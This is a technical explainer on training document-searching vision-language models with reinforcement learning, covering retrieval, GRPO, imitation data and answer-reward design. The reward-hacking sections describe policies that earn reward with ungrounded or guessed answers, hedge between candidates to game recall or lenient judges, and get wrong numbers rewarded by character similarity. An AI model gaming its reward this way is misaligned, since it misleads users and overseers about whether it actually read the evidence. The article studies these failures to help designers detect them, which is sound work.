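# Reinforcement learning for vision-language models that search and answer over documents: reward design and failure modes

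## What is being trained, and how reinforcement learning trains it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Connected to a search engine, it can answer questions over a collection of documents far too large to fit in its input. It writes a query, receives images of pages, enlarges part of a page where the print is small, and writes an answer. The model can be trained to do this with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, which is a rule for choosing the next piece of text or the next action. A trajectory is one full attempt at a question, including all the reasoning, the actions, the returned images and the final answer.

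### One question, from search to answer

*ColPali* (Faysse, Sibille and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of which hour of the day had the highest overall electricity generation in 2019 to illustrate how a search engine can match a question to a page image. The answer is in a chart with the hours along the horizontal axis, and the page doesn't need to state it in a sentence.

A trained model might first write a line or two of reasoning, saying that it needs hourly generation figures for 2019, and then a search query. The search engine returns the image of a page. The chart fills only part of the page and its labels are too small to read, so the model outputs the coordinates of a rectangle around the chart. Software crops that rectangle from the original scan and returns it enlarged. The model finds the highest point, reads the hour below it, and answers.

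Real trajectories have more wrong turns, as an example in *VRAG-RL* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows. The question was how many more dug wells than shallow tube wells an Indian irrigation census counted. The first search returned a map that coloured regions by their share of electric pumps and gave no counts. The model identified this problem in its reasoning and searched again with a narrower query. This returned a page with a table, which the model cropped to read the counts, 9.20 million and 9.10 million, and it answered 0.10 million. The researchers chose this example for display, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

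Cropping helps because the model's image encoder accepts a limited number of pixels, often far fewer than the scan contains, so a whole page is shrunk to fit. A crop from the original scan uses the same number of pixels to show a smaller area in more detail.

### Why the pages stay images

The older approach to document search extracts the text first. A parser or a character-recognition program (OCR) pulls out the words, a layout model marks paragraphs and tables, and a further step cuts the text into passages for indexing. The simplest pipelines discard figures and tables as noise. Running OCR on the electricity chart recovers only its title and axis labels, because the heights of the points, which give the answer, are not text. A written description of each chart can restore some of the lost information, but whoever writes it has to guess which facts a later question will need.

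A page-image retriever skips the extraction. ColPali, the retriever that Faysse and colleagues built, divides a page into 1,024 patches and computes one vector (a list of 128 numbers) for each. It does this once per page and stores the result. When a query arrives, the retriever computes a vector for each word or word fragment of the query, finds the patch that fits that vector best, and adds up these best fits:

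score(query, page) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨qᵢ, dⱼ⟩

Here qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query fragment, dⱼ is the vector of the j-th patch, and ⟨qᵢ, dⱼ⟩ is their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. For the electricity question, the fragment "hour" matched the printed words "hourly" and "hours" and the axis showing the hours.

On their own benchmark of ten retrieval tasks, Faysse and colleagues report an average ranking score of 81.3 out of 100 for ColPali. The best pipeline based on extracted text, which also used machine-written chart descriptions, scored 67.0. The gap was wide on scientific figures (79.1 against 40.1 for the best text pipeline) and narrow on healthcare documents (94.4 against 91.3). ColPali's training data included the training sets for some of the ten tasks, but this seems to matter little, since a variant trained on unrelated data lost only 2.2 points.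 These figures are from 2024, and the same paper reports a gain of 5.3 points from a newer underlying model.

### Searching in a loop

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches material from outside the model and adds it to the input before the model writes. In its basic form, the system sends the user's question to the search engine once, adds the results to the input, and lets the model answer. This works when the wording of the question leads to the right page. It fails on questions like another VRAG-RL example, which asks which of two stomach-acid drugs has the lower bioavailability. The question names one drug and describes the other only by its effects on liver enzymes and blood flow. The system needs a separate search to identify the second drug as cimetidine before it can look up that drug's bioavailability.

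The model works in a loop of thinking, acting and observing. At each turn it writes its reasoning and then one action between special markers. Software outside the model detects the markers, carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's input. The next turn depends on everything accumulated so far. The loop ends when the action is an answer or the model reaches the turn limit.

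The passages of reasoning form the reasoning chain. It lets the model plan a query or notice that a page lacks the needed number, but it also carries mistakes forward. In *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators sorted a large vision-language model's wrong answers by main cause, and the most common was misperceiving the image. In the paper's examples, the model misreads one detail partway through a chain, and the later steps build on the mistake while still reading coherently.

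*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the recipe for training such a loop by reinforcement learning, for text only. It treats the search engine as part of the environment, so training changes the model's queries but not the engine. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the gold answer, which annotators marked as correct, and 0 otherwise. Searches and reasoning earn no reward by themselves. The recipe also masks the retrieved passages, leaving them out of the update, because the model did not write them. Jin and colleagues report gains over RAG baselines of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter model. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, trains text models to search in much the same way, also without example reasoning to imitate.

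VRAG-RL, from May 2025, is an early version of the recipe for page images. It uses ColPali to search roughly 70,000 pages, adds cropping as an action, and rewards good searches as well as good answers. Wang and colleagues also reran the Search-R1 recipe in their own set-up. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 answered 14.1% of test questions correctly when pages came as recognised text and 21.3% when they came as images, while VRAG-RL answered 53.5%. Some of the 32-point difference between VRAG-RL and the image rerun may come from supervised training on example trajectories, which normally precedes reinforcement learning in VRAG-RL but was left out of the rerun.

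### Imitation first, reward second

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward. It gives the model finished trajectories, usually written by a larger model, and raises the probability of every next token (a word or a fragment of one) in them. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own trajectories and raises or lowers the probability of each one according to its score. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) expresses both methods in one formula that gives each training example a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 under supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative, so the model also learns from attempts that went badly. Reinforcement learning also suits models that search because it needs only the score at the end, and no gradient passes through a search engine.

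Most document systems use both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Supervised training on example trajectories before reinforcement learning is called a cold start, although Wang and colleagues use the term for reinforcement learning that begins without this stage. In VRAG-RL, reinforcement learning reduced the supervised model's rate of invalid actions from 9.4% to 5.1% and raised the share of trajectories it finished from 84.2% to 97.1%. These improvements are useful, but a model can finish every trajectory without an invalid action and still answer wrongly.

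The model receives a reward only after it has produced a trajectory. A verifier, which is any rule or model that computes a reward during training, gives the trajectory a numerical score. The verifier can be an exact match against the gold answer or a judge model, which is a language or vision-language model instructed to decide whether an answer is correct. An outcome reward scores only the final answer. A step reward scores an intermediate action, for example by checking whether a search retrieved the gold page, the page that annotators marked as holding the evidence. An outcome reward takes little work to compute, but *MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a trajectory fails, a right-or-wrong score does not distinguish a misread image from faulty reasoning over a correct reading.

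### GRPO, step by step

VRAG-RL uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematics. Earlier methods trained a second model, often as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that model and instead compares attempts at the same question.

1. For one question, the current policy produces a group of G trajectories. They differ because the model samples its words at random. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64 for mathematics. VRAG-RL, where every attempt involves searches and images, uses 5.
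2. The verifier gives each trajectory a reward r₁, …, r_G.
3. The procedure subtracts the group mean μ from each reward, so that a trajectory counts as good or bad only relative to its siblings.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation σ. The result is the advantage of the trajectory: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ. With an outcome reward, every token that the model wrote in trajectory i receives this same advantage.
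5. It updates the policy, raising the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with negative advantage, within limits.

The limits are the clip and the penalty. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the trajectory. For each token, training maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

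The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Raising the probability of a token with positive advantage beyond a factor of 1 + ε brings no further gain, nor does lowering the probability of a token with negative advantage below a factor of 1 − ε. This limits how far one lucky trajectory can move the policy in one round. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. The penalty is optional. Wang and colleagues typically set β to 0.01 in VRAG-RL and to zero when they skip the supervised stage, and Zhang and colleagues trained without the penalty.

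If all trajectories in a group have the same reward, every rᵢ − μ is zero and the question teaches nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the consequences for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of the G attempts are correct, the update that the question produces, before clipping and penalty, is

σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

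where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the correct and the incorrect attempts more likely. The factor σ is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all agree. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group falls silent is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. On a dataset of about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, this came to 44% of groups at G = 8. That percentage depends on how hard the problems were for the model behind the solve rates, so it does not transfer to documents, but the formula does. With VRAG-RL's groups of five, a question that the model answers half the time would yield a silent group in 6% of cases, and one that it answers one time in twenty in 77%. Rewards with graded parts, such as a score for the search, tie less often.

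Dr. GRPO and DAPO are two common variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, because this gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. DAPO discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward, since they provide no training signal, and samples more questions to replace them.

Because of steps 3 and 4, only the relative differences between rewards within a group matter, so adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number changes nothing. Suppose four of five trajectories find the electricity chart and misread it, while the fifth never opens the right page and guesses the correct hour. An outcome reward gives only the fifth a positive advantage, so training makes everything the model wrote in it more likely, including invented observations.

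### When the training reward and the goal come apart

This can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the training reward without doing the intended task better. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it using the training reward r(x, y) for an output y to an input x, and an oracle o(x, y) that expresses whether the output does what the designer intended. In hacking, r rises over training while o stays flat, rises far less, or falls. In the paper's leading example, the policy answers a question about a chart correctly and gets the reward, but supports its answer with visual evidence that the chart does not contain.

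That example is a failure if the designer wants grounded answers, meaning answers that rest on evidence the model found in the pages, but not if only the final string matters. A designer who wants grounding has a policy that gets full reward without it, and will probably find out when a guess from general knowledge is wrong. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists guessing from language and bypassing the image as a primary pattern of hacking in multimodal models. It attributes the pattern partly to sparse rewards, which give the same score to a hallucination that happens to be correct as to careful deduction.

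The gap can be large. When Yao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on chart questions with a reward for output format alone, the reward grew to 4.7 times its starting value while accuracy grew to only 1.1 times. They chose a bad reward deliberately, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate the gap under a sensible reward. Nobody has a true oracle in practice. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues use a much larger vision-language model as a judge and acknowledge that it is imperfect. "Oracle" here therefore means a stronger evaluation, kept out of training, that approximates what the designer wants.

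### The benchmarks

Most results on document search come from a handful of question sets. The most common is *SlideVQA* (Tanaka, Nishida and colleagues, 2023), which has 14,484 questions on 2,619 slide decks of 20 slides each. Annotators marked the slides that hold the evidence, and about half of the questions need several slides or a calculation. The original task is to find the evidence within one deck. *Unifying Multimodal Retrieval via Document Screenshot Embedding* (2024) made the task harder by searching 50,714 slides from all decks, so a SlideVQA score is hard to interpret without knowing how many slides were searched.

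Pooling also makes rewards harder to assign, because a question written for one deck may have several valid answers in a pool of thousands, and a verifier that accepts only one gold page will mark good searches as failures. *ViDoRAG* (Wang, Ding et al., 2025) introduces ViDoSeek to avoid this problem, with about 1,200 questions that each have a unique answer across some 6,000 page images. Some of the questions are new and the rest are refined from SlideVQA, so ViDoSeek is not fully out-of-domain (different in kind from the training data) for a model trained on SlideVQA.

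MMLongBench-Doc contains questions on single long documents and labels them by where the evidence is found (text, table, chart, figure or layout). *VISOR* (2026), a more recent search system for page images, uses 847 of these questions and notes that one question can have several labels. LongDocURL also uses long documents and tests understanding, numerical reasoning and locating elements on the page. MP-DocVQA extends an earlier set of questions on single scanned pages to multi-page documents. DUDE covers multi-page documents from many industries and includes questions that the document does not answer, where the right response is to abstain by saying that the answer is not there.

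## Choosing the actions, the starting model and the training questions

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already sometimes shows. A model that never writes a valid crop command gets no reward for cropping, however the designer scores crops. Before setting any reward, the designer has to decide which actions the model can take, how to get it to use them at all, and which questions to train it on.

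### Finding the page

VRAG-RL offers three actions: search, crop and answer. Later systems add to these or replace them. UniDoc-RL (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the model pick one of the returned pages before it reads further. Doc-V (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) works within a single long document and begins by showing the model thumbnails of every page. MM-Doc-R1 (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among a planner, a seeker and an answer agent. DocPilot (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the richest action set of the five, with six actions, including one that runs code and one that checks the answer, but it learns from examples alone, without reinforcement learning.

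| System | Searches in | Actions | What the trained model sees of a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRAG-RL | a collection | search, crop, answer | the page image and crops from the original scan |
| UniDoc-RL | a collection | search, select, crop, answer | the selected page image and crops |
| Doc-V* | one document | retrieve by query, fetch by page number, answer | thumbnails, then whole page images |
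| MM-Doc-R1 | one document | search, read, answer | text, including a second model's description of the page |
| DocPilot | one or several documents | navigate, extract, focus, solve, analyze, answer | thumbnails, parsed text and tables, page images and crops |

In a large collection, the search engine ranks pages by the query alone, without access to the original question or anything the model has read since. In UniDoc-RL, by Wang and colleagues, the search returns several candidates, and the model, which has the whole history in its input, picks which one to keep. The paper reports that this selection step raised recall, the share of gold pages found, from 79.7% to 85.0% on SlideVQA and from 74.8% to 85.7% on ViDoSeek. Selection can't recover a page that the search did not return. On MMLongBench-Doc, where search alone found 48.9% of gold pages, selection raised recall to only 52.7%.

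When the search covers a single document, the model can first look at every page at low resolution. Doc-V* shrinks each page to 256 × 256 pixels, prints the page number above it and tiles up to 36 pages into each overview image. Body text is illegible at that size, but large headings, tables and charts remain visible. A 100-page document then takes about 8,000 visual tokens (the units the image encoder passes to the language model), compared with more than 100,000 at full size. The model can open pages by writing a query, which returns up to four pages it hasn't seen yet, or by giving page numbers. Page numbers are useful when a question mentions "the table on page three" or when a table continues on the next page.

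Zheng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested the supervised model, before reinforcement learning, on MMLongBench-Doc. Without the overview, accuracy fell from 39.8% to 34.9%. Without queries, it also fell to 34.9%, and the model opened 14.2 pages per question instead of 6.4. Without fetching by number, accuracy fell to 35.2%. The overview would be too long for a large collection, since at about 80 tokens a page, VRAG-RL's 70,000 pages would take 5.6 million tokens.

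MM-Doc-R1 gets its overview from text. OCR software converts the document to text and builds a table of contents, which the planner uses to break the question into smaller ones. The seeker then searches the text with BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by matching keywords. BM25 doesn't require computing page vectors for each new document. But the many turns take time. Lin and colleagues measured an average of 154 seconds per question for their trained 8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 40 seconds for a single round of retrieval and answering.

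### Reading the small print

The VRAG-RL model gives the corners of a crop in the coordinates of the shrunken page, which is the only version it has. Before cutting the rectangle out of the original scan, software converts them:

x_scan = x · (w_scan / w_shrunk),  y_scan = y · (h_scan / h_shrunk)

Here w and h are the width and height of each version. Some vision-language models give coordinates on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1,000. Those coordinates need another conversion before this one.

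In the irrigation example from the previous section, the model cropped from (361, 366) to (721, 517). Suppose the scan measured 3,200 × 2,400 pixels and the encoder accepted 800 × 600. The table then took up 360 × 151 pixels of the shrunken page, about 54,000 of the 480,000 available. In the scan, the same rectangle measures 1,440 × 604, or about 870,000 pixels. The software has to shrink the crop a little to fit the encoder, but the table now gets the whole allowance of 480,000 pixels, nearly nine times as many as before. In general, if the region covers a fraction f of the page and the crop gets the full allowance, the gain in real detail is

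min( 1/f, (w_scan · h_scan) / (w_shrunk · h_shrunk) )

The second term is the limit set by the scan. If the scan is no larger than the version the model already has, a crop enlarges the print but adds no detail. A crop of the whole page has f = 1 and gains nothing.

Cropping has improved accuracy only modestly. In VRAG-RL, adding the crop action raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 54.9% to 57.1%. UniDoc-RL reports 66.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model with neither selection nor cropping, 70.0% with selection and 71.0% with both. The paper argues that cropping matters most on MMLongBench-Doc, where questions depend on fine detail, but in this comparison cropping added 0.7 points there, compared with 1.2 on SlideVQA.

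The average gains may be small partly because the models seldom crop. After supervised training, the UniDoc-RL model had a crop rate of only 2.4% on ViDoSeek, and some of its crops covered the whole page. Reinforcement learning raised the rate on every benchmark, to 13.3% on MMLongBench-Doc, and examples in the paper show tighter boxes. An action used on so few questions can't move the average far, even if it helps a great deal when used.

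DocPilot's results suggest that its focus action, which crops, zooms or isolates part of a figure, helps on questions about charts and figures. When Liang and colleagues removed the action, accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc fell by 7.2 points for charts and 11.9 for figures. They tested this with GPT-5.4, a large commercial model that they did not train, so the size of the effect may differ for a small trained model.

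MM-Doc-R1 uses separate models to find pages and to read them. The seeker, a text-only language model, sends a page number and a question to the reader, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which replies in text. Reinforcement learning trains only the seeker. This makes training simpler, but the system can't learn to read charts better, and the seeker loses reward when the reader misreads the right page.

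### Keeping notes, calculating and checking

As pages accumulate in its input, a model may search again for something it has already found. Doc-V* has the model end each turn with a short summary, and software repeats all earlier summaries at the next turn. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc fell by 3.4 points without the repeated summaries. If the model asks for a page it has already opened, it gets a one-line reminder instead of the image. The model also has to list which new pages it considers relevant, and a later reward can score that list.

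DocPilot's solve action has the model write Python code, which software runs, so that sums and comparisons don't depend on the model's arithmetic. In the analyze action, the model plans the work and checks any candidate answer against the collected evidence. If the check fails, the search continues. If the search reaches the step limit, the system reports insufficient evidence.

The check seems to matter more than the extra tools. With GPT-5.4, the full system scored 73.5% on MMLongBench-Doc. Without analyze, it scored 64.9%, just 0.4 points more than a version with only navigate and answer. Since the same model writes and checks the answer, it can make the same misreading both times. The 4-billion-parameter model that Liang and colleagues trained, which works from parsed text, scored 4.2 points higher overall on this benchmark than the same model reading the pages directly, but 9.8 points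 lower on questions about layout.

A larger action set is also harder to learn, because the model has more formats to get right and longer trajectories in which to make mistakes (large models took 8 to 11 actions per question in DocPilot). Software can help by offering only the actions that make sense at a given moment. In DocPilot, for example, the model can't extract evidence before it has selected a page.

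### The cold start

For the cold start, researchers give a larger teacher model the same questions, actions and search engine that the small model will have, and record what it does. Zheng and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the teacher, stress that it has to act in the real environment because each search changes what comes next. An example written without running the searches would show the small model results that the search engine might never return.

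Large models choose actions well but do not always place boxes accurately. For VRAG-RL, Wang and colleagues had Qwen-VL-max write the reasoning and the actions. Whenever Qwen-VL-max chose to crop, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which locates things in an image better, used the history to draw a replacement box, and the trajectory continued from the new crop. In UniDoc-RL, the program MinerU detected the paragraphs, tables and charts on the page, and the teacher, Qwen3-VL-235B, chose among the boxes around them or chose not to crop.

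The researchers then throw out the bad examples. The filter for Doc-V* has three parts:

1. Every turn must follow the format and contain exactly one valid action.
2. The answer must match the gold answer. Dates, counts and similar items must match exactly. For other answers, the filter uses ANLS, a similarity score between 0 and 1 that falls with the number of characters one would have to change, and requires at least 0.7. GPT-4o gets to rescue answers that mean the same in different words.
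3. The pages that the teacher listed as relevant must include at least one gold page. If they include none, GPT-4o decides whether they support the answer anyway.

This left 9,019 trajectories, 5,969 from MP-DocVQA and 3,050 from DUDE, all on documents longer than ten pages. Zheng and colleagues kept DUDE's unanswerable questions so that the model would also see examples of abstention.

For UniDoc-RL, Wang and colleagues kept only examples in which the teacher model's final answer was correct. They then trained an interim model on the SlideVQA examples alone and removed the questions from other datasets that it could already answer. This left 12,621 supervised examples, about two thirds of them from SlideVQA. VRAG-RL balanced its examples by length, from two to six steps, and by type of action.

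Of DocPilot's 38,690 training examples, 33,938 teach a single skill, such as finding a page or writing code, and the other 4,752 show a complete search. The model scored 59.1% on MMLongBench-Doc when it was trained on the single skills first, compared with 56.8% when it was trained only on complete searches.

Small models need this stage because GRPO learns from differences within a group of attempts at the same question. If none of the five attempts contains a sensible crop or a correct answer, there is little to reinforce. Much of the finished systems' ability also comes from imitation. In Doc-V*, the untrained model scored 55.2 on SlideVQA when it read all pages at once. With the new actions and supervised training it scored 73.8, and reinforcement learning raised that to 77.2.

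The supervised stage is not essential, at least for text models that can already follow instructions about tools. Lin and colleagues describe no such stage for MM-Doc-R1. Before any training, their 8-billion-parameter model answered 45.7% of the MMLongBench-Doc questions correctly by following its prompts. Training with standard GRPO lowered this to 44.7%, while training instead with a variant that computes the advantage differently raised it to 49.7%. In VRAG-RL, Wang and colleagues also note that supervised training harms the model's general abilities to some extent.

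Imitation doesn't make the model reliable either. In VRAG-RL, reinforcement learning reduced invalid actions from 9.4% to 5.1%. These included wrong crops and answers given before any retrieval, as well as format errors. Finished trajectories rose from 84.2% to 97.1%; unfinished ones often repeat the same useless search. The researchers usually give no reward for correct format after a supervised stage, so these improvements probably came from rewarding good searches and good answers. The invalid-action figures combine several kinds of error, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the drop came from fewer answers without evidence.

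### Leaving the returned images out of the loss

A trajectory mixes what the model wrote with what the software returned. Both kinds of training use a mask mₜ, which is 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for everything else. The supervised loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

L = − Σₜ mₜ · log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where π(xₜ | …) is the probability that the model gives to token xₜ after everything before it. The returned material still appears to the right of the bar, so the model learns what to write after seeing a page, but it never has to predict the page.

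Page images are not part of the loss, since the model produces only text and assigns no probability to images. The mask matters more for the text around them, such as page labels, reminders and search results. Without it, supervised training would teach the model to write this text itself, including invented search results. In reinforcement learning, a successful trajectory would raise the probability of text that the search engine chose. The mask has to distinguish even identical text by its source. In Doc-V*, Zheng and colleagues train on each summary where the model writes it and mask it where software repeats it later.

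In VRAG-RL, Wang and colleagues also average the update over only the tokens the model generates. If the average included image tokens, the few lines of reasoning in a trajectory with five page images would count for much less than those in a trajectory with one image, because each image adds hundreds of tokens or more.

### Choosing questions for reinforcement learning

Training by imitation should use examples of successful attempts, but reinforcement learning needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If every attempt in a group for the same question earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. The standard method is to have the starting model try each question several times and to keep mainly the questions it sometimes solves.

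Zheng and colleagues had the supervised model try each question four times and sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by the number of correct attempts. They then drew 2,048 questions that had not been used in the supervised stage, of which 10% were easy, 70% medium and 20% hard.

Four attempts give only a rough estimate of a question's difficulty. A model that solves a question one time in five will fail all four attempts 41% of the time, so the question may look unsolvable. Doc-V* trains with groups of eight attempts, and the same question would produce a group with no successes only 17% of the time. The estimate also becomes outdated as the model improves, because hard questions become solvable and medium ones become easy. Both are reasons to keep some hard questions.

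For UniDoc-RL, Wang and colleagues instead sampled five attempts per question and kept a question if the model retrieved the relevant pages but answered wrongly at least once, which left 5,537 questions. The rule allows questions that the model never solved. A right-or-wrong reward would give every attempt at such a question the same score and so provide no training signal, but UniDoc-RL also scores searches, selections and crops, and those scores can still differ between attempts. By design, the rule favours questions where the difficulty is reading or reasoning, so the model gets less practice at recovering from failed searches.

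### Flaws that pass the filters

Zheng and colleagues add reinforcement learning partly because a model trained on a teacher's examples inherits the teacher's biases, and supervised training doesn't reward it for searching efficiently. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove those biases, though. In UniDoc-RL, training brought the model's rate of cropping close to the teacher's, and on MMLongBench-Doc the two rates matched. Wang and colleagues present this as progress, and it is, compared with a model that hardly ever crops. But the training data treats the teacher's boxes as the correct crops, and one of the rewards compares the model's boxes with them. If the teacher crops too rarely, or crops whole tables rather than single rows, such a reward will preserve the habit.

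The mix of training examples can also create a bias that no single example shows. In DocPilot, starting with single-skill training raised accuracy on answerable questions by 4.0 points but lowered it on unanswerable ones by 4.4. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model had become more inclined to give answers its evidence didn't support.

A filter that checks only the final answer keeps trajectories that reach the right answer by luck, and the student learns their faulty reasoning too. The page check in Doc-V* removes some of these, but a trajectory passes if at least one of the pages it lists is a gold page.

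Gold pages can also be incomplete, because the same figure may appear in a summary, a table and an appendix when annotators marked only one of them. Zheng and colleagues allowed for this in the supervised examples by letting GPT-4o accept a trajectory that cited no gold page. Their evidence reward in reinforcement learning compares the model's pages with the gold pages without this exception, so it can penalise behaviour that the supervised examples taught.

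Gold answers can be wrong too, and UniDoc-RL's method of choosing questions may favor those with wrong gold answers. Wang and colleagues prioritized questions that the teacher had failed, reasoning that these were probably hard. Some will be, but on others the teacher will have been right and the gold answer wrong, so the reward will penalize correct reading. A person could check a sample to estimate how many are of each kind.

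Questions that the model can answer without the page are harder to spot, because choosing by difficulty tends to favour them. One VRAG-RL question asks which of two drugs has the lower bioavailability, so a model that guesses at random is right half the time. In four attempts, it has an 87.5% chance of getting some right and some wrong. Those mixed results make the question look ideal for training, even if the model has learned nothing from the pages. UniDoc-RL's condition that the model retrieve the right pages doesn't help, since a model can retrieve a page and still guess.

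The remedy is to have the starting model attempt each question several more times without the pages. If the model succeeds about as often without them as with them, the question rewards guessing or general knowledge as much as reading, and the designer can drop it or make its answer harder to guess.

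## Rewarding the answer, including the answer that the document does not say

The verifier for the final answer usually compares the text of the model's answer with the gold answer. It should accept a right answer in different words and reject a wrong answer that looks similar, but no method in use does both reliably. In a test, these mistakes miscount a few answers. They matter more in training because any kind of wrong answer that earns a reward becomes more common.

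### Comparing the text

Exact match is the strictest rule. It gives 1 if the model's answer ŷ is identical to the gold answer y and 0 otherwise, usually after software has removed differences in capitals and punctuation. Apart from guessing, a model can do little to exploit it, but it rejects correct paraphrases. In VRAG-RL, Wang and colleagues call exact match too strict for anything longer than a short answer about data, and say that it makes training inefficient. If all five attempts in a group give the right answer in words that differ from the gold answer, all five score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If one of them uses the gold answer's wording, only that one gets a positive advantage, and the model learns the wording.

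Average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which also appears in the filter for Doc-V*'s supervised examples, gives credit for similar spelling. For a single answer it is

s(ŷ, y) = 1 − d(ŷ, y) / max(|ŷ|, |y|)

Here d is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, and |y| is the length of y in characters. The "average" in the name is over the questions in a test. For reinforcement learning, Zheng and colleagues use s as the answer reward if it is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The answer reward makes up 60% of the total.

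Scoring by character similarity can reward wrong numbers. If the gold answer is "2019" and the model answers "2018", one character in four differs, so s is 0.75 and the wrong year passes the threshold. Suppose four of a group's eight attempts answer "2018" and score 0.75, while the other four give unrelated answers and score 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, each "2018" has an advantage of +1, the same as "2019" would have had in its place. Training then reinforces the misreading. Under exact match, all eight attempts would score 0, and the group would not reinforce the wrong answer.

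Doc-V* switches to exact match for what Zheng and colleagues call identifier-like answers, such as dates, counts, phone numbers and email addresses. They don't say why, but the arithmetic is a good reason to switch, and it applies equally to percentages and sums of money, which their examples leave out.

Other rules compare whole words. Recall is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the gold answer. F1, the official metric of SlideVQA, combines them:

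F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The irrigation question from the first section shows how differently these rules can score the same answer. It asks how many more dug wells than shallow tube wells the census counted. Suppose the gold answer is "0.10 million". The VRAG-RL model gave the third answer below, and the others are made up.

| Answer | Right? | Exact match | ANLS, threshold 0.5 | Recall | F1 |
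|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 million | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| There are 0.10 million (or 100,000) more Dugwells than Shallow Tubewells. | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 million | no | 0 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 million or 0.20 million | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |

Recall gives full marks to the last answer, which names two numbers without choosing between them. Adding words never lowers recall, so an unsure model scores best by listing every candidate it can produce. Wang and colleagues warn that models trained on recall can exploit this and produce repetitive answers that destabilise training, though they give no figures. F1 penalises the extra words, but it penalises the correct full sentence more than either wrong answer.

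Longer answers pose a different problem because two descriptions of the same thing may share hardly any text. In an example from Doc-V*, a booklet's cover offers something for 2,500 euros. The supervised model gives the product's name, while the model after reinforcement learning describes it as a supplement containing facts, maps, flags and templates. Both answers come from the same lines on the cover. If either were the gold answer, the other would fall well below the 0.5 threshold and score 0.

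A reward of this kind also teaches the model to answer in the style that scores well on the metric, so a test score can overstate how well the model reads. On DUDE, reinforcement learning raised Doc-V*'s score from 58.1 to 64.5. On the three benchmarks that supplied no training questions, the gains were 2.3 to 3.4 points. DUDE supplied training questions and also scores answers by ANLS, so its larger gain may come from familiar documents, answers better fitted to the metric, or both.

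### Using a model as the judge

A judge model can match "100,000" to "0.10 million". In VRAG-RL, Wang and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. It receives the question, the gold answer and the policy's answer, and outputs True or False, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. The prompt includes a note that the policy's answer may contain information beyond the gold answer. The judge receives no page, so it can't detect an error in the gold answer or check whether the additional information appears in the documents.

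Wang and colleagues argue that the judge makes training more stable than exact match or recall does. This is plausible because a judge that accepts paraphrases leaves fewer groups in which good answers all score 0. They cite an appendix as evidence, but it describes the judge and repeats the claim without comparing training runs. Their ablation of the rewards doesn't isolate the judge's effect either.

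VRAG-RL's test results also come from a model that marks each answer right or wrong, and the paper doesn't name that model. If it is the same judge used in training, the reported accuracies of 53.5% and 57.1% count as correct any wrong answers that the policy has learned to get past it. The comparison with the Search-R1 rerun on extracted text, which was trained with a rule-based reward, would then favour VRAG-RL by an unknown amount. A designer can avoid this problem by scoring the test with a different judge and having a person mark a sample of the answers.

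The two example answers in VRAG-RL show a milder effect of the same reward. The prompt asks for the answer alone and gives "Beijing" as an example, but in both cases the trained policy writes full sentences that restate its evidence. A judge that ignores extra information gives the policy no incentive to be brief. The extra text does no harm here, but longer answers give a policy more room to hedge.

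On the question about the two stomach-acid drugs, for instance, a policy could name famotidine and add that some sources point to cimetidine. The response would contain the gold answer, and the judge might treat the rest as additional information. The designer can test a judge for this before training by giving it a few hundred deliberately wrong answers, including hedges between two candidates, restatements of the question, vague answers that would fit many documents, empty answers, and answers that only assert their own correctness. The share of each kind that the judge accepts shows where the policy could earn reward without answering correctly.

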